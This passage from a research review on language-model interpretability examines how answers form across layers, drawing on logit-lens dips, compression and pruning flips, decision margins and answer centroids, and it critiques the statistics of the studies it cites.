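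Deng attributes these differences to the data and methods that each company uses for instruction tuning. The increases in Qwen2.5 are well supported, with $t$ statistics of up to 9.7. The decrease in Llama is much less certain, because its $t$ of −2.31 corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.02 and Deng made at least eight such comparisons. Even if instruction tuning had no effect in any of them, at least one result this extreme would turn up about 15% of the time. The newer Qwen3-8B also shows a decrease, but it isn't statistically significant.

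Even if the differences between families are real, the recipe may not have caused them. The models also differ in their original training, and Llama and Mistral each have only one base–instruct comparison.

Llama's small dip also depends partly on the task. Deng built another 200 pairs to test role binding, or keeping track of who did what to whom. In an invented example such as "Anna thanked Ben", the model would have to identify who was thanked, and swapping the names would reverse the answer. On the role-binding pairs, the dip is 0.29 for Llama-3-8B and 0.47 for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 0.05 and 0.16 on negation. So Llama does show wrong preferences in its middle layers, on a task that depends more on the relations between words.

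### Late layers that help and late layers that harm

*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), another study of negation, also shows late layers correcting a preference. A 28-layer model is told not to use a certain word. Under the logit lens, the word's probability stays near zero through layer 21 and then rises sharply. If the model follows the instruction, the probability peaks around layer 25 and then falls; otherwise it keeps rising to the end. Because the correction comes in the last few layers, a reading at layer 24 would reveal little about whether the model will avoid the word.

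Zhou and colleagues found that late attention made answers to negated prompts worse. When they restricted attention from a chosen layer onwards to the first token and the current one, accuracy on these prompts rose from 50.5% to 67.8% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 65.9% in Mistral-7B. These gains are somewhat inflated because the researchers report the best starting layer for each model on the same prompts. But accuracy improved in all six models, and the best starting layer was always in the second half of the network.

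Zhou and colleagues disabled attention in only a few layers of Llama at a time and found two effects in nearby layers. Attention around layer 14 helps the model process the negation. Attention around layer 17 promotes words associated with the negated concept, such as "frog" after "not an amphibian".

The prompts may explain the contrast with Deng's results. The untrained Qwen models already answer about 97% of Deng's held-out texts correctly, so their late layers nearly always end on the right word, whatever the middle layers prefer. On prompts that models often get wrong, like those of Zhou and colleagues, late layers could replace a right answer with a wrong one much more often.

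In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 12B successfully corrects an answer. On a question such as "What is not the capital of Spain?", the effect of "not" reaches the final token around layers 22 to 25, mainly through other words such as "the capital of". Later attention heads then retrieve "Madrid" less strongly, while MLP neurons promote another city. Subtracting the average effect of "not" from the final token's vector restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. As Deng's transplants suggested, attention to the original text in later layers matters here too.

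### Which right answers fail after compression

If some right answers depend on a late correction, compressing the late layers should make those answers fail first. Deng tested this with several kinds of compression. Low-rank compression replaces a weight matrix with the product of two narrow ones. At rank 64, this reduces a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix from 16.8 million numbers to about 524,000. Structured pruning removes whole channels from a layer, and block dropping removes whole layers. Quantisation keeps every weight but rounds it to a few bits.

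Answers with a large dip were 3 to 7 times as likely to flip under late-layer low-rank compression, block dropping or structured pruning. The dip did not predict which answers would flip under quantisation.

A simple calculation shows why the two kinds of damage might behave so differently. Let $m_{\text{mid}}$ be the right answer's margin after the middle layers and $m_L$ its final margin. The late layers contribute the difference between them. If compression removes a share $\alpha$ of that contribution, the new final margin is

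$$m' = m_{\text{mid}} + (1-\alpha)(m_L - m_{\text{mid}}).$$

Two answers can have the same final margin of 2.0 but different margins after the middle layers, such as +1.0 and −1.0. The late layers then add 1.0 to the first and 3.0 to the second. If compression removes 70% of the late layers' contribution, the final margins fall to +1.3 and −0.1, so only the answer with the wrong middle-layer preference flips. In general, an answer with a negative $m_{\text{mid}}$ flips once the fraction removed, $\alpha$, exceeds $m_L/(m_L - m_{\text{mid}})$, which is 67% here.

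Quantisation instead introduces small errors in every layer. If these errors shift both final margins by random amounts of similar size, each answer flips only if its margin falls by more than 2.0, regardless of its earlier path. In that case, the two answers are equally at risk from quantisation but not equally at risk from damage to the late layers, a difference that is visible in their paths but not in their final margins.

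The calculation leaves out normalisation and treats compression as a simple weakening of the late layers. Deng also tested that weakening directly by attenuating the late layers' contributions. On role binding, 29.3% of the answers with a large dip flipped, compared with 3.4% of those with a small one. Part of this result follows from the definition of a dip, because an answer that is wrong before the late layers must become wrong if their contribution is removed. The test is still a useful check on the measurement, because a dip that was only an artefact of the reading would not pick out the answers that depend on the late layers.

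A large dip is unlikely to be just a sign of a narrow final lead. In the quantisation results, failure has a correlation of −0.30 to −0.35 with the final margin but only +0.06 to +0.12 with the dip. If the dip were just a proxy for the final margin, it should have predicted these failures as well.

Some of these results are based on few failures. On negation, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B kept at least 94% of their right answers after late-layer low-rank compression, leaving at most 17 failures among 278 items. If 16 failures split 12 to 4 between the large-dip and small-dip halves, the ratio would be 3, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time. The link between dip size and failure is more credible because it appears under several kinds of damage and again on role binding.

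Quantisation results depend heavily on the rounding method. When Deng used one scale per channel, rounding to three bits left Qwen2.5-7B with 45% to 46% accuracy and Llama-3-8B with 55% to 59%. With separate scales for small groups of weights, as is common in practice, accuracy at three bits was 87% to 89%. At four bits, only one to four of about 270 answers failed, which left few failures to test a predictor on.

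An independent study gives a reason to expect dependence on late layers to matter little for quantisation. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026, *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*) examined facts that models recalled correctly at full precision but not after four-bit quantisation. They rounded the layers step by step, starting from the first. Rounding just the first few layers caused most of the damage in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, while accuracy declined evenly with each further layer in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, so the late layers had no special role in either pair of models.

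Their logit-lens readings also show that the right answer still emerges in the quantised model's middle to late layers, but more weakly than at full precision, and another token overtakes it. Keeping the first two layers at eight bits restored 68% of Llama's failed answers. The study used GPTQ, a quantisation method Deng couldn't run, and a different task, so it supports the general explanation but not Deng's exact numbers.

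Deng suggests that quantisation may still involve the same late correction when whole models are compared, because Llama has a smaller dip than Qwen and survives three-bit rounding better. This is only a conjecture, since with just two models, any difference between them would correlate with the difference in survival.

### Training a model to avoid the dip

Ordinary fine-tuning rewards a model for the right final answer, whatever its middle layers prefer. Deng compared this with training that adds a penalty whenever the wrong word leads in a logit-lens reading between 30% and 85% of the model's depth. Both versions used LoRA, the same texts and the same amount of training. The test texts for the 1.5B model combined verbs and sentence frames that were not in the training set, and those for the 7B model used entirely new verbs, facts and frames.

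The penalty acts on lens readings, so an improvement in those readings would be weak evidence. The dips below are therefore measured by transplantation. The last column gives accuracy after low-rank compression of the middle layers.

| Model | Fine-tuning | Wrong dip | Accuracy after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | none | 0.129 | 73% |
| | final answer only | 0.360 | 90% |
| | with dip penalty | 0.043 | 98% |
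| Qwen2.5-7B | none | 0.230 | 70% |
| | final answer only | 0.378 | 87% |
| | with dip penalty | 0.068 | 94% |

The penalty cut the dip by 67% in the smaller model and 70% in the larger one. Training on the final answer alone made the dip 2.8 times as large in the smaller model and 1.6 times as large in the larger one. Before compression, both kinds of training brought accuracy to between 99.6% and 100%, so they are hard to tell apart by the model's output. In the 1.5B model, the penalty also harmed predictions on general text less.

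These results show that models with similar final accuracy can have very different middle layers. They give less support to the idea that the dip determines how well a model survives compression. Training on the final answer alone increased the dip in both Qwen models but also made them much more robust. When the late layers were compressed, which is where a large dip should matter most, the 7B model trained this way still answered 99.9% of the texts correctly, compared with 93.8% before any fine-tuning.

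The formula for $\alpha$ may explain this. If fine-tuning raises the final margin from 2.0 to 6.0 while the middle-layer margin worsens from −1.0 to −1.5, the late layers can lose 80% of their contribution before the answer flips, up from 67% before fine-tuning. So the dip may work well for identifying which of a model's answers are fragile, but poorly for judging which of two models is more fragile unless we also know their final margins.

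Deng trained the 7B model with and without the penalty, using three random seeds for each. After middle-layer compression, the version with the penalty did better for every seed, significantly so for two of them. After three-bit rounding, it averaged 53% accuracy and the other version 49%, but the difference wasn't significant for any seed. This agrees with the finding that the dip doesn't predict quantisation failures.

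Llama-3-8B had little room to improve, since its dip was only 0.049 before training. The dip fell to 0.021 after training on the final answer alone and to −0.061 after training with the penalty. Nearly all its answers survived middle-layer compression after either kind of training. The effect of ordinary fine-tuning on the dip therefore differs between model families, as does the effect of instruction tuning.

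Deng also proposes watching the dip during training. Five versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with different methods and penalty strengths, all reached their best accuracy within 30 steps, but their dips kept diverging. Final dips of 0.66, 0.56, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.06 corresponded to accuracies after compression of 88.7%, 85.0%, 90.0%, 97.5% and 97.5%. Deng calls the relation monotonic, but the version with the largest dip did better than the one with the second largest. The two versions with the smallest dips did clearly better than the other three, but five runs are too few to show how precisely the dip predicts accuracy after compression.

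Deng also trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B to reverse their preferences. Both reached 100% accuracy on the new answers within 150 steps. Qwen's commit depth rose from 0.52 to 0.64, which suggests that its middle layers kept the old preference and its later layers overrode it. Deng calls this change a patch. Llama's commit depth fell slightly, from 0.44 to 0.41, and Deng calls its change a rewrite.

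### Longer texts and freely written answers

Most of the evidence comes from short artificial texts in which two single words compete. Deng is the only author, and all the results except the training comparison in the 7B model come from single runs. A pattern in how one person built a few hundred sentences could affect many of the results at once, and testing more models doesn't protect against that.

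The pairs are also easier than other tests of negation. On questions that Yoon and colleagues adapted from six established datasets, eight models repeated their original answer to the negated question in 37% to 71% of the cases where that answer had been correct. Claude Sonnet 5, one of the two closed models tested, did so in about 40%. Models repeated the original answer more often when they were more confident in it. The correction fails in such cases, so results from pairs that models nearly always answer correctly may not carry over to harder questions.

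Deng tested whether the findings extended to short stories in ordinary language. When the test still compared a fixed set of possible answers, cases with a large dip were again significantly more likely to fail after structural damage. In a set of texts graded by complexity, late-layer compression flipped Llama's answers in 62% of cases when the text contained one relation and in 90% when it contained two, but the dip did not increase steadily with complexity. Deng discarded the most complex level because its texts repeated the key relation near the question, which made them easier.

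Free generation is harder to study because a compressed model may still prefer the right answer but fail to write it in a usable form. The dip doesn't predict this kind of failure. In Qwen, the failure sets in so abruptly that Deng found no level of damage at which some but not all written answers failed. Llama's written answers deteriorate gradually, but a comparison at equal damage requires such a level in both models. It is therefore still unknown whether the dip predicts which freely written answers will fail.

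## What happens to the margin when layers are removed

Removing layers from a model is another way to find out when its answer forms. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so the output of layer 23 can go straight into layer 25 and the model still runs. If the answer was already fixed by then, removing layer 24 should do little harm. Engineers also remove layers to reduce the computation needed to run a model, a practice called layer pruning. Accuracy often changes little over the first several removals and then falls sharply.

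In *Understanding Performance Collapse in Layer-Pruned Large Language Models via Decision Representation Transitions* (ICML 2026), Shi, Liu and colleagues link the collapse in a pruned model's performance to the answer margin. They report that a model tolerates losing layers after the point where the correct option becomes its top choice, but fails once pruning reaches earlier layers. Their data fit this account well for two Llama models and less well for Qwen3-4B.

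### Decision Margin and Option Frequency

Shi and colleagues use the plain logit lens and take the correct option $c$ as the reference. Their Decision Margin is the answer margin averaged over $N$ questions:

$$\mathrm{DM}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big(z_{i,c}(\ell) - \max_{j\neq c} z_{i,j}(\ell)\Big),$$

where $z_{i,j}(\ell)$ is the logit of option $j$ on question $i$ after layer $\ell$. The silent phase is the stretch of layers where this average stays negative, and the decisive phase is the stretch where it stays positive. The transition point is the layer where it crosses zero.

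With four options, the Decision Margin is negative on average even when the scores are noise, because it compares the correct option's score with the highest of the other three. If the scores vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, the margin averages about −0.85. With two options, it averages zero. A positive margin therefore takes more evidence on a four-option test than on a two-option one.

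Option Frequency is the share of questions on which option $j$ ranks first after layer $\ell$:

$$\mathrm{OF}(\ell, j) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y_i(\ell) = j\big],$$

where $\hat y_i(\ell)$ is the leading option on question $i$, and the bracket counts 1 if that option is $j$ and 0 otherwise.

This second measure matters because a fixed preference for one letter can look like a firm decision. Suppose that A leads every other letter by 3.0 on every question, and that the correct answers are spread evenly over the four letters. The distance to a flip is always 3.0, but accuracy is 25%. The Decision Margin is −1.5, the same as in a model that trails by 1.5 on every question but varies which wrong letter it prefers. Option Frequency separates the two cases, because the first model chooses A 100% of the time. If A were correct on 80% of the questions, the same fixed preference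 would give a Decision Margin of +1.8. But an even spread of choices doesn't show that they are right, since random guessing also produces one, so the two measures have to be read together.

In Llama3-8B, the same letter is the preferred answer to most questions up to about layer 13. The answers then spread across the letters, and from layer 18 the frequency of each letter closely matches how often it is correct. In collapsed models, the preference for one letter lasts to the output, so their near-chance accuracy comes largely from a bias that the remaining layers no longer overcome.

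### Removing one layer at a time

To choose which layer to remove, Shi and colleagues use a score called Block Influence. It measures how much a layer turns the residual stream vectors $h_t$ of the tokens $t$ in a set of sample texts:

$$\mathrm{BI}_\ell = \sum_t \Big(1 - \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\cos\big(h_t^{(\ell)}, h_t^{(\ell+1)}\big)\Big).$$

Here $h_t^{(\ell)}$ and $h_t^{(\ell+1)}$ are the vectors before and after the layer, and clipping treats a negative cosine as zero. A layer that doesn't change any vector's direction scores zero. The researchers compute the score for every layer on 256 questions, remove the layer with the lowest score and measure the shortened model's accuracy, Decision Margin and Option Frequency. They then recompute all the scores and repeat.

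If a removal lowers accuracy by more than a set limit, the search abandons that sequence of removals, chooses the same number of layers afresh from the full model and continues from there. For example, the seven layers removed from Llama3-8B are layers 18 to 24 (numbered from 0), but the eight removed at the next step are layers 21 to 28, so layers 18 to 20 are restored. These restarts favour removals that lower accuracy less.

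The main tests are school science questions (ARC-Challenge and ARC-Easy) and everyday scenarios to complete (HellaSwag). The paper doesn't state whether the Llama models are instruction-tuned. The last two columns below describe a pruned version of each model that the paper classifies as collapsed on the science questions.

| Model | Layers | Transition point | Relative depth | Layers removed | Of these, before the transition |
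|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 18 | 56% | 12 | 1 |
| Llama2-7B | 32 | 19 | 59% | 12 | 1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36 | 30 | 83% | 11 | 8 |

In both Llama models, the first 11 layers removed are all at the transition point or later, and the 12th is the first from the silent phase. In Qwen, the fourth layer removed is layer 2, deep in the silent phase, yet the paper classes the resulting model as not collapsed. Pruning the silent phase therefore doesn't always cause the immediate collapse that Shi and colleagues describe.

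They also report a correlation of −0.96 between the depth of the transition and the share of layers a model can lose before it collapses. The correlation covers several datasets but only three models, two of which have almost the same transition point. Any large difference between Qwen and the Llamas would produce a strong correlation, whatever caused the difference.

Qwen's transition point also comes later than layer 25, where its ranking settled in the tests by Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal. The studies used different prompts and questions, but an average margin can also lag behind a ranking. If the correct option leads by 0.1 on 87 questions and trails by 1.0 on the other 13, accuracy is 87% but the Decision Margin is still slightly negative. Llama2-7B's Decision Margin on HellaSwag is negative at every layer even before pruning, and its accuracy is close to chance.

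### Layers next to the transition

Shi and colleagues also removed single layers and pairs of layers around layer 18 of Llama3-8B and measured accuracy on seven datasets. The averages below are separate for the four datasets with four answer options (ARC-Challenge, ARC-Easy, HellaSwag and MMLU) and the three with two (PIQA, WinoGrande and BoolQ).

| Layers removed | Position | Accuracy with four options | Accuracy with two options |
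|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | silent phase | 77.1% | 71.8% |
| 17 | silent phase | 65.3% | 73.3% |
| 18 | transition point | 74.8% | 72.1% |
| 19 | decisive phase | 78.1% | 73.0% |
| 16 and 17 | silent phase | 58.0% | 69.5% |
| 17 and 18 | both sides | 50.5% | 70.8% |
| 18 and 19 | transition and after | 62.9% | 71.5% |

Removing layer 17 does far more damage than removing layer 19, as the paper emphasises. But removing layer 16, which is also in the silent phase, does only a little more damage than removing layer 19. Removing layers 18 and 19 together does nearly as much damage as removing 16 and 17. The fragile part seems to be a narrow band on both sides of the transition, not the whole silent phase.

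The damage is also confined to the four-option datasets. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, the model scores 81.2% without layer 17 and 77.9% without layer 16. Accuracy on WinoGrande couldn't fall far, because the model never scores above 59% there, but PIQA and BoolQ stay near 80% in every version. Layer 17 therefore can't be necessary for every decision. It may help the model match an answer to one of four labels, in which case it matters more for the test format than for the knowledge being tested.

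### Whether the damage reveals a decision step

Shi and colleagues conclude that pruning the silent phase prevents the model from reaching its decision. Early removal could also do more harm simply because it disturbs more of the network. If $F_k$ is what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream, removing layer $j$ changes the final state to

$$h'_L = h_L - F_j(h_{j-1}) + \sum_{k>j}\big[F_k(h'_{k-1}) - F_k(h_{k-1})\big].$$

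Removing a layer takes away its own contribution to the margin and alters the input to every later layer. In a 32-layer model numbered from 0, removing layer 2 alters the input to 29 later layers, while removing layer 28 alters the input to only three. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* also reports that computations in the second half of the network depend very little on each other. The combined effect on the margin should therefore be small when a late layer is removed, whether or not there is a decision step earlier in the network.

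The comparison of layers 16 and 17 is the paper's best control. If general disruption explained the harm, removing layer 16 should do at least as much harm as removing layer 17, because it disturbs one more layer. Instead, it does much less. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found something similar when they tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 200 short sums. Removing certain layers near the middle sharply reduced how often the first token of the answer was right. Both results suggest that certain middle layers have specific functions, but not that those layers make the decision itself.

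A second control adds random noise to the residual stream, scaled to the typical size of the values at each layer. A variance of 0.02 already lowers the Decision Margin markedly in the silent phase, while the margin holds up much better in the decisive phase. This rules out an effect peculiar to deleting layers, but not general disruption, because early noise also passes through more layers. The lead is also larger in the decisive phase, so the same disturbance reverses fewer answers.

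Fine-tuning partly restored the positive margin in Llama3-8B with 12 layers removed, but not with 13 or 14. With ten removed, all after the transition, the fine-tuned model averaged 84.6% on the seven datasets. Shi and colleagues take these results as evidence that training can't replace the silent phase. However, removing any 13 layers reduces a model's capacity. Llama3-8B has 14 layers from the transition onwards, so they could have removed 13 of these and kept every earlier layer, but the paper reports no such comparison.

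The last control uses centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers treat the same inputs as similar. With half of Llama3-8B's layers removed, the final states averaged over all tokens still most resemble layer 24 of the full model, but at the token where the answer appears they most resemble the much earlier layer 9. The damage is therefore worst where the answer should form. General disruption could also produce this pattern, because that position depends on attention to collect information from all the others.

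Evidence from other studies is mixed. Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers and found that only the first was crucial for predicting ordinary text. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted layers or swapped neighbouring ones and found that models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy. Having many layers after it therefore does not by itself make an early layer fragile. But Lad and colleagues also propose that the residual stream starts to align with the vocabulary in the second half of the network. The transition point, like the hard decision layer, could mark where an answer becomes readable rather than where the model selects it.

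Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, make the best case that removing layers causes general disruption. They damaged eight instruction-tuned models by adding noise, zeroing weights, silencing MLP neurons or removing random layers. Within a model, short-answer tasks failed in nearly the same order under all four kinds of damage, with a median correlation of 0.90, and tasks with small final margins tended to fail first. Removing layers can therefore lower accuracy on a task because its margin was small, even if no special decision step was damaged.

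Wang and Bagci also planned to test whether removing only late layers does a different kind of damage, but only three models had enough usable tasks. The order of failure under late removal correlated with the order under noise at only 0.53 to 0.54 in two of them, and at −0.04 in Qwen2.5-7B. This evidence is too limited to settle the question, but it fits Deng's finding that damage to late layers selects particular answers.

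### Why the average can hold while particular answers fail

Although they seem to conflict, Deng's finding and the small effect of late pruning on accuracy can both hold, because average accuracy falls little when the failures are concentrated in a few answers. In *Wrong Before Right*, cancelling the contribution of the last 15% of Qwen2.5-7B's layers lowered accuracy on negation only from 98% to 95%. But 11% of the answers flipped in the third of the pairs with the largest dips, and none flipped in the third with the smallest. An 11% flip rate in one third of the pairs lowers overall accuracy by less than four points.

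Gains can also cancel losses. If pruning turns a share $l$ of all answers from right to wrong and a share $g$ from wrong to right, accuracy changes by $g - l$, but a share $g + l$ of the answers has changed. For example, if the late layers correct five answers in 100 and make three others wrong, removing those layers lowers accuracy by two points but changes eight answers.

*Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to answers that change between right and wrong when a model is compressed, and called them flips. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) compared published results for compressed models, mostly quantised ones, with those for their originals. In 1,707 comparisons, the share of items that flipped was typically about five times the net change in accuracy. Accuracy was identical in 145 comparisons, but in 128 of those the two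 models got different items right. These figures don't come from layer pruning, but flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy score there too.

The Decision Margin hides individual answers in the same way. If the correct option leads by 1.0 on 85 questions and trails by 1.0 on 15, the average is +0.7 and the model counts as decisive, although it still needs later layers to get any of those 15 right. Pruning late layers can then leave most answers unchanged but remove the corrections that Deng describes. Shi and colleagues report only averages, so their results are compatible with this explanation but don't test it. A direct test would be to record each question's margin in the full Llama3-8B just before layer 21, remove layers 21 to 28, and check whether the questions the pruned model gets wrong are those where the correct option was still behind.

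Multiple-choice accuracy also understates how much late pruning harms longer answers. Shrestha and colleagues removed a quarter of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's layers by Block Influence and retrained the pruned model on the original model's responses. It kept nearly 90% of its performance on classification tasks such as multiple-choice questions, but only 63.4% on tasks that require written answers, including maths and code. In the pruning path that Shi and colleagues report for Llama3-8B, the first quarter of the layers removed all come after the transition. Choosing a letter takes one token, but a written solution may take 200. If each token had a 1% chance of an error that spoils the solution, only 13% of 200-token solutions would avoid one.

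## Answers found in the model's internal state without the output vocabulary

Most measurements in the earlier sections apply the model's output matrix to a middle layer, so a sudden jump may only show where that matrix begins to decode the answer. In the second version of *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana read answers without that matrix by checking whether questions with the same answer produce similar residual stream vectors, and the answers still appeared abruptly.

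### Averaging the states behind each answer

The test uses open questions, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?", instead of the multiple-choice exams in the first version. Rana drew 2,256 facts from the public database Wikidata, with only 62 possible answers (24 countries, 16 cities, 12 languages and 10 sports), so each answer fits many questions. Rana asked each question in up to three wordings. Rana tested four instruction-tuned models, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and two versions of Llama (3.2-1B and 3.1-8B), which answered 48% to 67% of the plainly worded test questions correctly.

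Rana recorded the residual stream at the last token of the prompt after every layer. The average of these vectors over all the questions to which a model gave the same answer is the answer centroid:

$$c_a = \frac{1}{|Q_a|}\sum_{q\in Q_a} h_q,$$

where $Q_a$ is the set of questions that the model answered with $a$, and $h_q$ is the state for question $q$ at that layer. A question that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" counts towards Chile's centroid.

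Rana reads the answer to a new question by finding which answer of the same kind, such as one of the 24 countries, has the centroid nearest to the model's state. Readability is the share of questions for which this matches the answer the model then gives, whether right or wrong.

Raw distances would be misleading because a few dimensions of the residual stream take much larger values than the others. Suppose a state has only two numbers, and the first typically varies by 100 between questions and the second by 1. A question's state is (500, 1), Chile's centroid is (520, 1) and Peru's is (501, −1). The raw distances are 20 to Chile and 2.2 to Peru. If we divide each number by its typical variation, the distances become 0.2 and 2.0, so Chile is nearer. This rescaling is called whitening. Rana applies it to the 128 directions in which the states vary most and leaves out the rest.

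Questions about the same person or town are close copies of each other. If the plain question about Aníbal Ponce helped form Argentina's centroid, a reworded version could lie near that centroid simply because it contains his name. Rana therefore built the centroids from questions about half the subjects and measured readability on questions about the other half.

### A jump within one layer

Rana defines the onset layer as the first one at which readability has covered half the distance from chance to its peak.

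| Model | Layers | Onset layer | Relative depth | Readability one layer earlier | Readability at onset | Peak readability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 15 | 47% | 32% | 71% | 94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 20 | 71% | 28% | 67% | 92% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 26 | 62% | 35% | 83% | 92% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16 | 10 | 62% | 35% | 74% | 86% |

The size of the step matters here, as it does for the hard decision layer. The single step into the onset layer covers 61% to 84% of the remaining distance to the peak.

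Two controls show how high readability would be if the state contained nothing about the answer. When Rana paired each question with the answer to another question of the same kind, readability fell to 6% to 8%. A reading based only on the question's spelling, which can hint at a person's nationality, reached 11% to 18%. Before the jump, readability is already 20% to 55%, and it doesn't rise as the jump approaches. Rana suggests this early signal comes from what a model associates with the subject's name before it retrieves the fact.

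This is good evidence that the logit lens doesn't create the abrupt onset. In Llama-3.1-8B, the jump comes three layers before the point where the ranking of answer letters settled in Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests. The two sets of questions are too different to treat those three layers as a measured delay.

Readability doesn't show when the answer to an individual question settles. In Llama-3.1-8B it rises by another 23 percentage points after onset at layer 15, so at least 23% of the questions were not yet nearest to their final answer's centroid at onset. Rana doesn't report how often the nearest centroid changes for a single question, so the number of reversals is unknown.

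Like a rank, the nearest centroid can make a gradual approach look sudden. Rana's second measure, tightness, avoids this problem and doesn't use whitening:

$$T = \frac{D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{within}}}.$$

Here $D_{\text{between}}$ is the average squared distance of the centroids from their common centre, and $D_{\text{within}}$ is the average squared distance of a question's state from its own answer's centroid. Tightness rises 16- to 25-fold from its lowest to its highest value. On a log scale, the steps into and out of the onset layer account for 16% to 32% of this rise; they would account for 5% to 13% if every layer contributed equally. For example, if two steps account for a quarter of a 20-fold rise, they multiply tightness by $20^{0.25}$, or about 2.1. So the states gather faster around the onset, but most of the gathering happens at other layers, and it continues for about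 ten layers after the onset.

Rana notes that in trained classifiers, networks that sort inputs into fixed classes, each layer improves the separation between classes by a roughly constant factor, without such a jump. A language model may differ because attention can move an answer from earlier tokens to the last token all at once.

The jump is also much smaller for sports, at 7 to 19 percentage points, than for countries, cities and languages, at 41 to 52. Sports are the only answers that aren't names, so the evidence for an abrupt onset comes mostly from names. But sports also have at most ten candidates, all from a single type of question, and Rana can't tell which difference explains the smaller jump.

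### What the centroids represent

Questions with the same answer often share a topic or wording, so the centroids might reflect those instead of the answer. Rana tested this by building centroids from one type of question and using them to read the answers to other types. If the centroids represent the answer, those built from questions about people's citizenship should also identify countries in questions about towns and films. At 90% of depth, readability across types was 91% in Llama-3.1-8B and 76% to 90% in the other models. Centroids built only from plain questions identified the answers to reworded questions about as well as the standard centroids did.

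Every question answered with "Argentina" also leads to the same output word, so the centroid might be nothing more than that word's direction in the output matrix. To check this, Rana removed the output directions of every token in all 62 answer names. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the remaining state is

$$h^{\perp} = h - UU^{\top}h.$$

The logit lens would now give every answer name a logit of zero, so it could not tell the answers apart. Readability using the centroids, however, was still 94% in Llama-3.1-8B and 85% to 91% in the other three models at 90% of depth. The states therefore contain a good deal of information about the answer that the logit lens can't read. Rana cautions that this information may still be a plan to produce the word, because in the middle of the network such a plan need not lie along the output directions.

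When two models answered a question differently, each model's state at onset was usually closer to its centroid for the answer it gave than to its centroid for the other model's answer. This was true for 66% to 88% of such questions, depending on the pair of models.

Rana also built centroids by grouping questions by their true answers. At 90% of each model's depth, the nearest centroid matched the true answer in 61% to 75% of test questions, which is 6 to 13 points higher than the model's accuracy on the plain questions. Part of this gap probably comes from the easier task, since the nearest centroid must be one of at most 24 candidates, while a model can reply with anything. The gap could also mean that the states contain some right answers that the models don't give.

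### Moving a state from one answer to another

To test whether the models use this information, Rana took questions that a model had answered wrongly and moved their states towards the right answer:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}}).$$

Rana subtracted the centroid of the model's wrong answer from the internal state at the last prompt token and added the centroid of the right answer. Rana changed one layer at a time and let the model continue as usual. Each model had between 121 and 233 suitable wrong answers.

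At 90% of depth, moving the internal state towards the right answer corrected 97% of the wrong answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, 94% in Qwen2.5-7B and 83% in Llama-3.2-1B. Random moves of the same length changed 14% to 34% of replies but produced the right answer in only 2% to 4% of cases. Moves towards a third answer produced that answer 82% to 95% of the time. At every depth tested before the onset, moves towards the right answer corrected at most 1% of the wrong answers.

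The centroids lie further apart in later layers, so later moves are also larger. Moves are 3–5% of the state's length at 20% of depth and 42–49% at 90%. But size alone doesn't explain the early failures. At the last depth tested before the onset, full moves of 5–8% of the state's length corrected at most 1% of errors. At the first depth tested at or after the onset, half moves of a similar size corrected 4–16%.

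In Llama-3.2-1B, Rana tried even larger moves at the layers before the onset. Moving the state by 17% of its length corrected 36% of the errors at the onset layer but at most 2% at earlier layers. Even moving it by 44% corrected at most 4% at those earlier layers, no more than a random move of the same size.

Rana warns that late moves could write the answer into the state directly. Let $d$ be the answer direction for the right answer over the given one, and let $r$ be the norm of the state. If we ignore the change in the norm, the move raises the right answer's margin over the given one by

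$$\frac{d\cdot(c_{\text{right}}-c_{\text{given}})}{r}.$$

If this amount is large enough, the reply changes even if the remaining layers don't use the centroids. The random moves don't rule this out, because a random direction in 4,096 dimensions has only about 1/64 of its length along $d$. Moves to a third answer could also produce that answer directly. Rana removed the output directions when measuring readability but not when moving states, so repeating the moves with those directions removed would be a useful test.

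The corrections at the onset layer are more convincing than the higher correction rates near the output, because more layers still have to process the altered state. In Llama-3.2-1B, six layers remain after the onset layer. Even so, altering the state there may work partly by supplying the answer in a form that the remaining layers pass on unchanged.

Early moves may fail because the answer reaches the last token only at the onset and overwrites whatever Rana added earlier. Rana didn't test this explanation, but *MicroLens* (2026) gives an example of the delay, in which Gemma-3-4B-it completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". At the token "Dallas", the Jacobian lens showed "Texas" among its top five words from about layer 7, and replacing Texas with California there made the model answer "Sacramento". At the last token, "Texas" became readable only at layer 23, followed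 by "Austin" at layer 26.

The same replacement at the last token left the answer as "Austin", although "Texas" was readable there. By then, the model apparently no longer used the state's name to find the capital. Rana's readability results could in principle also reflect information that the models don't use, so the moves are essential to the claim that the models use the centroids.

### Near misses

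A model may fail to name the right country but still choose it from a list. Rana calls a wrong answer a near miss if the model picks the right option in at least three of four orderings of a four-option version of the question, and a gap otherwise. The distinction helps show whether the model was close to giving the right answer.

For each wrong answer, Rana ranked the centroids by their distance from the state at the onset layer and noted the rank of the right answer. Rana compared this rank with the right answer's rank in the model's final output probabilities, and with the model's confidence, measured by the average log-probability of the tokens in its reply.

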